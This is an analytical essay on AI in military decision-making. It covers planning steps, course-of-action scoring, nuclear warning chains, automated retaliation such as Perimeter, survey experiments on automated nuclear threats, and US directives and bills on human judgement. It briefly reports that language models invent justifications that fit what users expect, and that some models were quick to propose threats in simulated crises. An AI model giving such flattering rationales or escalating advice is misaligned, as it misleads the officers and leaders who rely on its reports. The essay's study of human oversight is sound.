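American military staffs plan campaigns using a seven-step joint planning process. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* groups these steps under broader planning functions. The sequence is the same for long-term plans and for plans made quickly in a crisis, according to NDU Press (2017). Combining the three methods with the question of authority suggests the following division of the work.

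| Step | What a machine may do | What a person must settle | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning initiation | Collect orders, earlier plans and recent reports | The political aim, the limits on force and the time available | Leaders write down the aim before staff consult the tool |
| 2. Mission analysis | Summarise intelligence and list gaps and assumptions | What the problem is, and how much risk to accept | Staff trace every crucial fact to its original source |
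| 3. Course-of-action development | Draft options and test them against distance, fuel and available forces | Which options deserve work, including doing nothing | Staff write their own list before they see the machine's |
| 4. Course-of-action analysis and wargaming | Play the enemy many times and record the results | The criteria for success, and which enemy reactions are credible | Staff fix the criteria before the first game and vary the game's goals |
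| 5. Course-of-action comparison | Calculate totals and show when the ranking changes | The weights and any minimum standards | A separate team scores the plans |
| 6. Course-of-action approval | Retrieve the evidence behind a claim | Whether to adopt, change or reject a plan | The decision-maker sees the rejected options and any dissent |
| 7. Plan or order development | Draft schedules and annexes, and find contradictions | Rules of engagement, and what to delegate and for how long | A named officer answers for each part |

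The aim, the acceptable risk, the weights and the final choice are matters of authority, so better software would not move them from the third column to the second. People judge which enemy reactions are credible only because nobody has shown that models do it reliably. A headquarters should review that entry as evidence accumulates, and might find that a model and an officer together do better than either alone.

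A leader who takes part only at step 6 formally controls a choice that others have already narrowed. Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy*, by a former Pentagon official who oversaw a review of autonomous weapons policy, warns leaders against the "false antidote of ultimate control". The table therefore also gives leaders work at steps 1, 2 and 5. This takes more of their time, and staffs introduced long planning procedures partly to save leaders' time.

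The same essay divides strategy-making into diagnosis, decision-making and assessment. Diagnosis means understanding the situation and where it may be heading, and it covers the first two planning steps. Decision-making means choosing whom to fight, why and how, and it covers the other five. Assessment means checking later whether the diagnosis and decisions still hold. None of the seven steps includes assessment, although American doctrine treats it as a separate function that continues after the order is issued.

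Machines are well suited to one part of assessment, checking forecasts against events. When staff record at step 4 that they expect a rival to withdraw within 30 days, software can raise a warning on day 31 if the rival has not withdrawn. The Brookings essay gives the example of Syria in 2012, when many senior American policymakers believed that President Bashar al-Assad was losing badly. They relied too much on the analogy with Libya and misjudged what was at stake for him. The essay argues that AI could have found patterns that called such assumptions into question. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and hindsight makes the useful patterns easy to pick out. Even with a perfect warning, leaders would still have to decide whether to change the plan, change the aim or accept a longer war.

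### Comparing two courses of action

Step 5 shows how a calculation can separate evidence from politics. Suppose a rival has closed a strait to shipping. Plan A is a quick strike on coastal missile batteries, and plan B is a slower operation in which allied warships escort merchant ships. Staff score each plan from 0 to 10, with 10 being best.

| | Speed | Safety from escalation | Allied support |
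|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan B | 5 | 7 | 7 |

A plan's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. A government that mainly fears a long closure might choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

A = 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8

B = 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.8

A government that mainly fears a wider war might choose 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

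A = 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.5

B = 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.6

The two governments accept the same scores but choose different plans because they weight the scores differently. The weights are political, but anyone can contest the scores with evidence. Suppose staff gave B a 5 for speed because they believed the allied warships were three weeks away, then learned that most were already in the region. If they raise the score to 7, B's total under the first government's weights rises to 7.0, and B overtakes A without any change in policy.

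Software can also show which disagreements matter. Subtracting one total from the other gives:

A − B = 4 × (weight of speed) − 4 × (weight of safety) − 3 × (weight of allied support)

If safety and allied support are weighted equally, A ranks first only when the weight on speed is above about 0.47. A minister may find it easier to say whether speed matters about as much as safety and allied support combined than to choose three decimal weights.

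The same method shows where more analysis would be wasted. Suppose experts cannot agree whether A's safety score should be 2 or 5. A's total would lie between 6.6 and 7.2 under the first government's weights, still above B's 5.8, and between 4.0 and 5.5 under the second government's weights, still below B's 6.6. Neither government needs to settle that disagreement before choosing, but the first should check where the allied warships are.

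Scores and weights are not fully separate, because the effect of a weight depends on how people use the scale. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, B beats A by 6.2 to 5.6. If a cautious scorer never gives less than 5 for safety, A's 3 becomes a 5, its total rises to 6.4, and A wins. The scorer has reduced the influence of the government's concern about escalation without changing the weights. Staff can prevent this by writing down what a 3 and a 7 mean before they score anything.

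Adding up scores also lets high scores on some criteria make up for a low score on another, however low. A plan with 10 for speed, 0 for safety and 10 for allied support would total 8.0 under the first government's weights and beat both A and B. A government that would never accept such a plan should set a minimum score for safety. A minimum of 4 would rule out A under either set of weights. Setting that minimum is another political choice, and so is choosing the criteria, which in this example leave out civilian deaths.

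As with the boarding threshold, staff who consult a language model should ask it for the six scores and the evidence for each, then weight the scores themselves.

### Stating aims early and labelling machine-made content

People who see an attractive plan first may choose weights that favour it. Standard staff procedure gives some protection by having planners set the evaluation criteria before they wargame the options. Leaders can add a further safeguard by stating their aims and weights before they see any machine output.

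The best evidence for setting criteria before seeing the options comes from hiring. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported that people choosing a police chief tended to call a qualification important if the male candidate had it. The bias disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the candidates' sex. Military planning lacks a comparable test, but *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that the way a decision-support system frames a choice can undermine careful judgement.

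This requires one meeting of senior people when they are busiest. Leaders, like Kennedy's advisers, may also not know their weights until they see what is possible. They should be free to revise the weights, as long as someone records the change and the reason. A minister who raises the weight of speed from 0.2 to 0.6 after seeing plan A may have learned something, and should be able to explain what it was.

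Labelling machine-made content takes almost no time if software adds the label. The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship might have asked more questions if the report had been labelled. But the word "AI" alone may have little effect, since the West Point cadets responded much more to whether an adviser had been extensively tested than to whether it was an AI. A useful label would therefore give the exact system, its test record on this kind of task and the original sources of the claim.

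Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026) cites substantial evidence that transparent design can raise users' trust without improving their decisions. It adds that people interpret a statement such as "90% confident" differently depending on their job. An airport security officer may find that too low to let a bag through, while a doctor may find it suspiciously high for a diagnosis.

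A language model's explanations can do harm. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites research showing that language models invent justifications that fit what users expect. These justifications make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A link to the original intercept is therefore more useful than a paragraph of the model's reasoning.

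### Checking and attacking a plan

The argument for an independent second analysis is the strongest, provided that the second team works from separate evidence. It is harder to find studies showing that second analyses improve real military plans, and checking can make performance worse. Bainbridge describes an older experiment by Arye Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer help, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

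This safeguard takes the most time, so staff should use it selectively. Suppose a plan rests on 40 factual claims and an officer needs an hour to trace each one to its source. Four officers would need ten hours to check them all. If only eight could change the ranking of the plans, they could check those in two hours. The calculations in the previous example show how to find those claims.

Staff can also use a model to criticise a plan rather than write one. Probasco and colleagues list this among the uses that companies and governments advertise. They mention a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, that evaluates and challenges analysts' conclusions. Brookings also recommends using AI to test the assumptions behind a strategy.

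The main argument for using models to criticize plans is that their errors do less harm. People may die if a model wrongly recommends a strike, but a wrong objection only takes staff time to answer, as long as they remain free to dismiss it. However, there is little published evidence that such criticism improves decisions. Brookings expected in 2018 that AI would "not suffer from confirmation bias", but language models can reproduce that bias when they fit their reasons to a user's expectations. Staff should therefore not tell the model which plan the commander prefers. They should also avoid using the model that drafted the plan, because it may repeat its own mistakes.

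A model can produce fifty objections in a minute, but a staff may need days to examine them. Brookings warns that more information can lead to indecision. Planners can limit the work by asking the model only for assumptions that would defeat the plan if they were wrong, with evidence for each, and having an officer choose which ones to investigate.

### Delegation that expires and practice without the tool

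Probasco and her co-authors recommend that commanders authorise a decision-support system for a particular time, place and context, and be able to reverse that authorisation, because these systems tend to fail when conditions differ from those in the training data. For example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might not work on Russian or German landscapes. If the authorisation expires automatically, someone has to consider whether conditions have changed before renewing it.

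The CSET report describes the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that can fire automatically. Crews switch on its automatic mode only under strict conditions and according to an established protocol. A headquarters could use the same approach for software that redirects surveillance drones, letting it operate within one area for 72 hours before returning the task to an officer. The evidence for this approach comes from military practice, and no experiment has measured its effect on planning.

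Each renewal requires a short review, and tired staff may begin to renew permission without checking. Permission could also run out in the middle of an attack, so the order should state what happens when it expires. The officers who would take the task back must still be able to do it.

For that they need practice without the tool. The 1951 report warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual flying. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulators where that was impractical. She added that training should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate unforeseen faults.

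More recent evidence suggests that people can lose recognition skills as well as manual ones. A 2025 study examined four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the decline, and it does not show how much practice would have prevented it. Nobody has published a comparable figure for military planners.

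A staff that runs one exercise in five without the tool gets a fifth less practice with it. That loss matters if the tool is good, and commanders will be tempted to drop those exercises first. They can learn more from the exercises by giving the same problem to a second team that has the tool and comparing the plans. Small Wars Journal argues for tests of this kind, which measure how people and software perform together, because a model's benchmark scores are weak evidence of joint performance.

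Comparisons like these would also provide some of the missing evidence for the other safeguards. CSET recommends that units record their systems' flaws and their users' mistakes, as the armed services already do with accidents. Such records would let a ministry measure how well its reviewers perform. An earlier CSET brief, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, recommends that senior decision-makers help test the systems they will rely on. This would take them away from other work, but it would show them in peacetime how often the systems are wrong.

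In a crisis, a staff will not have time for everything. With six hours to prepare options, it could still hold the meeting on aims and weights, keep the automatic labels, and trace the few claims that would change the ranking. It would probably have to limit the model's criticism of the plan to a handful of assumptions. The officers would need to have practised without the tool beforehand, and the rules on what they may delegate would need to be in place already.

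## Nuclear launch decisions and automated retaliation

A head of state who hears that nuclear missiles are on the way has minutes to decide how to respond, while planning staffs usually have hours or days. Launching nuclear weapons is also the decision that governments have most widely promised to leave to humans. Most of these promises concern the leader's order, but most of the automation is in the steps before it.

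### From warning to launch

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The chain from sensor to launch has five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Automation that exists or has existed | Automation proposed or in development |
|---|---|---|---|
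| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Semi-automated detection and tracking | Software that removes false tracks and spots faulty sensors |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | A Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike | Tools that combine satellite, radar and other intelligence |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on possible responses | Little is public | Tools that present the combined picture to the leader |
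| Order | The leader decides | The Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass this power to an officer | An American system that would respond automatically |
| Execution | Crews confirm the order and launch | Computers relay the order and guide the missiles | AI that protects command networks from cyberattack |

Much of the new work concerns missile warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. The Space Force has suggested an application that would instantly show warning crews what type of missile they are tracking.

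Selective data can bias the estimates made at the second stage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that Soviet officials fed their assessment program, VRYAN, selective data that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased estimates contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. At the advice stage, a language model that drafted the options might be quick to propose threats, as some models were in simulated crises.

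Few specialists want to keep AI out of every step of the chain. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, calls that position "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to greatly improve warning and detection. He would reserve the launch decision for the president. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority for now, though work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command continues.

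### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). An official Chinese summary also included this point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

The sentence covers only the launch order, not the warning, assessment, targeting or advice that precede it. It does not define "human control" or provide a way to check compliance. An arrangement would arguably comply even if software detected an attack, judged it real, chose the targets and gave the president three minutes to press a button. The readout adds that both leaders want to develop military AI prudently, but it specifies no limits.

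Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the statement as a basic principle to build on. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He was more concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He had no assurance that the next administration would carry the statement forward. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not rescinded it.

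The United States went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk quotes, by committing to keep people involved in every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warnings and advice, although someone still has to decide which actions are critical. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the National Security Council, says Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year. He describes the text with China as much simpler and would not call it an agreement.

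Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having committed to limiting AI in nuclear command. The other nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, are not on their list. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about national positions and the meaning of terms such as "human control".

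In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. According to the United Nations, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

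The resolution covers whole command systems, so a government could keep the launch decision for its leader and still reject outside rules on its radars and software. The votes therefore do not show that the nuclear states want machines to launch weapons. They do suggest that it will be harder to get these governments to accept binding rules on the earlier stages than on the launch decision itself.

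### How an alarm can settle the decision

A leader who keeps sole power to launch still has to rely on other people and machines to learn that an attack is under way. How much an alarm should count depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the probability of an attack before the alarm sounds, *h* the share of real attacks that set off the alarm, and *f* the probability of a false alarm when there is no attack. Then:

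P(attack | alarm) = (a × h) / (a × h + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in 100,000, an alarm that day means an attack is about 9 percent likely. If the chance is one in 100 on a day of grave crisis, an alarm means an attack is about 99 percent likely.

The machine performed identically in both cases. The difference comes from *a*, which depends on judging the other side's politics and intentions. Agahi similarly says that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether they are a threat. If a program like VRYAN also supplies *a*, leaders can receive a frightening forecast and an alarm that seems to confirm it, and the forecast's bias will affect how everyone interprets the alarm.

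A second sensor can change the estimated probability of an attack. Suppose ground radar would also detect 99 percent of real attacks, and it detects nothing. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, the crisis-day probability falls from 99 percent to 50 percent. But radar can't detect missiles until they rise above the horizon, and the leader may not be able to wait that long.

Land-based missiles take roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Suppose detection and assessment take 8 minutes, and sending the order and getting one's own missiles out of their silos takes 12. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide. If a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15 minutes, the leader has no time to decide. If faster software cut detection and assessment to 3 minutes, the leader would have 15 minutes to decide in the case of a land-based missile, provided that nobody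 used the saved time to brief more options.

More information does not always help a leader in those minutes. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Few presidents would know the warning system's faults as well as Petrov did, and a leader with 10 minutes and a high-confidence assessment on the screen may formally decide but have no practical way to disagree.

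### The case for automatic retaliation

All of this assumes that human control makes nuclear war less likely. Some strategists argue that giving up control would sometimes prevent a war or win a confrontation without one.

The argument starts from a weakness in nuclear threats. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. If NATO intervenes anyway, Russia's leader must either accept the setback or launch and risk nuclear retaliation. Launching is far worse for Russia, so a rational leader would not launch. NATO can predict this, so the threat does not deter it.

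The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Russia's leader could make a similar commitment with a machine that launches whenever NATO intervenes. Schwartz and Horowitz note that computers do not take into account whether a launch is irrational unless someone programs them to. A leader can also hand launch authority to junior officers or put missiles on high alert, but a person must still choose to fire.

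The threat does not have to be certain to work. Let *q* be the probability of a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes, N the harm of that strike to NATO, and K the harm of abandoning Estonia. If nothing else matters, NATO does better to back down when:

q > K / N

If a nuclear strike is 20 times as bad as abandoning Estonia, NATO should back down once *q*, the probability that standing firm leads to a strike, exceeds 0.05. If NATO estimates *q* at 0.02 when a person controls the weapons and 0.10 when a machine does, the switch to a machine changes its decision from standing firm to backing down, even though it still thinks a launch is unlikely.

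Another argument for automating retaliation is that it could proceed even if an enemy killed a country's leaders and cut its communications before anyone could order a response. An enemy could then not escape retaliation by striking the leaders first. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones were shortening the time to respond so much that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

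The survival argument depends on a machine that responds only after nuclear weapons have exploded. To carry out its threat over Estonia, Russia would need a machine that responds to conventional aircraft and missiles. That machine would be much more dangerous.

### Perimeter

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a defensive system known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Its basic operation is well documented. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still reach the Soviet leaders. If it could not, it treated them as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

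Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority and left the launch to a person. *Out of the Loop* states in its abstract that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system, which makes Perimeter seem a stronger precedent than it is. Elsewhere in the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous, which better fits their description of it.

Accounts differ on whether Perimeter could ever have launched missiles with nobody involved. The journalist David Hoffman reported in his 2009 history *The Dead Hand* that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep officers in the bunker. Accounts also differ on the system's purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as a way to guarantee retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, told *Wired* in 2009 that it also protected against a hasty launch, because leaders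 who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait.

A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot check how it works now, or whether Russia has added AI or removed the officer. Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so although it could have ensured retaliation, it could not have made Soviet threats more believable to people who did not know it existed.

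### Experiments on British voters and MPs

Nobody has used an automated launch system to coerce another state, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments. Each described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the baseline version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the other two versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had used them. In one of these, the decision to launch stayed with Putin, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

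The first study surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023. Everyone read the baseline and then one of the explicit threats. Respondents put the chance of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin controlled it, and the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the one Putin controlled.

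That study's automated version included a statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Because a real system might have an override, the researchers removed this statement and the matching one about Putin for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

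The third study surveyed 117 British members of Parliament in October 2024. It used the softer wording, and each MP read all three versions.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to intervening with missiles or aircraft (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
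| Chance of an accidental nuclear launch | not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of how likely a deliberate or accidental launch was. But it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support intervention than when humans controlled the threat, a net change of roughly ten MPs.

This result fits poorly with the theory that automation works by making a launch seem more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

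The MPs also leaned towards intervening in every version, even though they put the chance of a nuclear strike near 40 percent. By the formula above, someone who intervenes when *q* is 0.385 must consider the strike less than about 2.6 times as bad as abandoning Estonia. The averages may hide disagreement among the MPs on both questions, but it seems more likely that many were not weighing the two harms this way. A duty to an ally, or a refusal to reward nuclear blackmail, is hard to express in terms of K and N.

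Respondents only read about a crisis, which is very different from being in one. The scenario also told them that the system was real and switched on, which a state would find very hard to prove in practice. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state would be unlikely to share its source code as proof and would have good reason to bluff, but they argue that a threat can work even if its target only partly believes it.

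They do not recommend automation. They call their effects "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to avoid automated launch. They say that NATO countries should never adopt it because of the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation, but fear that a government losing a conventional war, or expecting an attack on its leadership, might take those risks anyway. Their proposals include threatening sanctions against states that build such systems and negotiating a binding ban. They concede that a ban would be extremely hard to verify, but think that states would face greater consequences for breaking it if they had promised publicly to comply.

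### False alarms and threats that nobody can withdraw

The most direct reply to automated retaliation is that machines make mistakes. A small daily risk adds up over time. If a system has a one in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake each day, the chance of at least one mistake in ten years is:

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31

A government could reduce this risk by switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union intended with Perimeter. At the same daily rate, thirty days of operation would carry a risk of about 0.3 percent. But unusual flights, jamming and cyberattacks are most likely during a crisis, so the daily rate might be much higher then. Developers also cannot measure that rate well. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war, and that an opponent could manipulate what the system sees.

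The risk of a launch caused by a false alarm depends heavily on what triggers the system. Perimeter checked for explosions on the ground, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. The imaginary Russian system in the experiments would fire when its radars and satellites detected NATO missiles or aircraft, so a false detection could set it off before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

A machine that works as designed can still fire when its owner no longer wants it to. In October 1962 Kennedy's advisers agreed that if Soviet missiles shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack a missile site. Four days later a missile shot down a U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, but Kennedy did not order the attack. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. A machine programmed to carry out the earlier decision would have attacked while the two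 governments were close to a settlement.

An override would solve this problem but weaken the threat, because the enemy would know that the leader could still back down. In the second study, the effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed the line about the computer's final decision, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Both sides can also automate their threats. If NATO responded with a machine that intervened automatically, neither government could stop the resulting conflict.

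### A rival's reasons to strike first

The strongest argument for automated retaliation is that it can reduce the temptation to strike first, although automation can also increase it. Suppose a state that struck first would suffer only 40 percent of the damage it would suffer if its enemy struck first. If it cared only about limiting that damage, it would do better to strike once it thought an enemy attack more than 40 percent likely. But if its enemy had a dependable automated system like Perimeter that guaranteed full retaliation, striking first would not reduce the damage.

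The deterrent effect of automated retaliation depends on the rival believing both that the machine will survive an attack and that it will not fire by mistake. A rival that fears a mistaken launch will think an attack more likely than before the machine was deployed. A rival that thinks it can disable the machine's sensors or communications can again hope to limit the damage from retaliation. If a rival both fears a mistaken launch and thinks it can disable the machine, it has more reason to strike first than it would without the machine.

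Some evidence suggests that people would act on such a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

States can also ensure retaliation without a machine. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to officers in some circumstances. An officer could misuse this authority, but could also notice that the situation differs from what the instructions assumed.

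Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger retaliatory forces the most reliable protection against automated threats. Forces that can survive an attack also let a leader wait for radar, or even an explosion, to confirm an alarm. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and discussing technical "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. But waiting is risky because an attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos before anyone gave the order to launch them. The United States and Russia still keep many of those missiles ready to launch within minutes.

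## Laws and directives that reserve decisions for people

A government can limit machine decisions through a defence ministry directive, a statute, a treaty or a contract with a supplier. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone, while a new statute needs a vote of the legislature and a treaty needs other states to agree. In the United States, most limits on military AI are still directives and memos.

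### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It binds the department's staff and the armed services. It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has chosen. Designers must build both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

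Senior officials review an autonomous weapon for compliance before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. It also does not clearly define its main phrase (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). American officials have defended the flexible wording by arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. They have a point, since requiring a person to approve every shot would make some missile defences useless. But the wording gives reviewers no standard by which to reject a weapon. Suppose a drone may attack any armoured vehicle it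 finds within a ten-kilometre square for one hour. The directive would allow one reviewer to decide that the commander exercised enough judgement by choosing the square and the hour, and another to insist that a person confirm each vehicle. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

The directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover software that finds a target, ranks it and drafts the order to strike it, as long as a person gives the order.

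### The strategy and the order of 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a department-wide AI strategy that aims for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The strategy also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" to the department's contracts for AI services. In June President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

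Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech at SpaceX in January. He said that for national security the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning software that does not do quite what its makers intended. This is partly a value judgement, like the ratio of C to M in the boarding example, and a defence secretary has the authority to make it. But it also includes a factual claim that safeguards slow adoption. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disputes this and holds that responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

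Directive 3000.09 stayed in force, so the same staff are now under orders both to move quickly and to conduct reviews. A later secretary could rewrite either set of orders without approval from Congress.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. In June 2026 it voted 18 to 9 for its draft of the annual defence policy act, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The draft would bind the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association reports that it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but that it would also impose these duties:

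- human operators must be able to supervise a system;
- they must have a way to intervene or shut it down, with a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- the system must give them adequate monitoring data;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
- the Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- nobody may use AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

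The duty to keep records may be the most useful of these for accountability. If investigators had such records for the strike on the school in Minab, they could see whether an algorithm had proposed the building or had only displayed an old entry from the target database.

Most of the committee's language follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill is meant to define "appropriate levels of human judgment," but its two levels only classify weapons by how dangerous a failure would be. Level 1 covers weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 covers those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. The bill doesn't specify how much more judgement a person must exercise at Level 2. Both levels go through the same review, although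 AI software at Level 2 also needs a privacy assessment. Reviewers would therefore still have to guess how much human judgement is enough.

The review has more exact requirements. Before anyone builds a prototype, an under secretary must verify that the weapon will either finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask the operator before continuing. Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary must verify that training and controls have been shown to let people exercise judgement, and that someone will watch for changes in the surroundings or the data. A separate test office must confirm that the weapon works under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

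Each verification would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would not need its own. An expiry date is sensible, but three years is long for software that developers may replace within months. Similar models can also behave differently, as two versions of Llama 3.1 did in the 2025 benchmark of crisis advice.

The bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors from the review and supervision rules if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notifies Congress, and no defence committee objects within 30 days. The supervision requirement therefore depends partly on how well the machine performs, whereas the ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon has no such exception. A summary of a separate bill, the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), gives the reasoning behind such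 bans. It calls on militaries to name the decisions that must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", but it then adds that some decisions are too risky for machines, which is partly a claim about how well machines perform.

The nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch, whereas the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also promised human involvement in the steps that inform that decision. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

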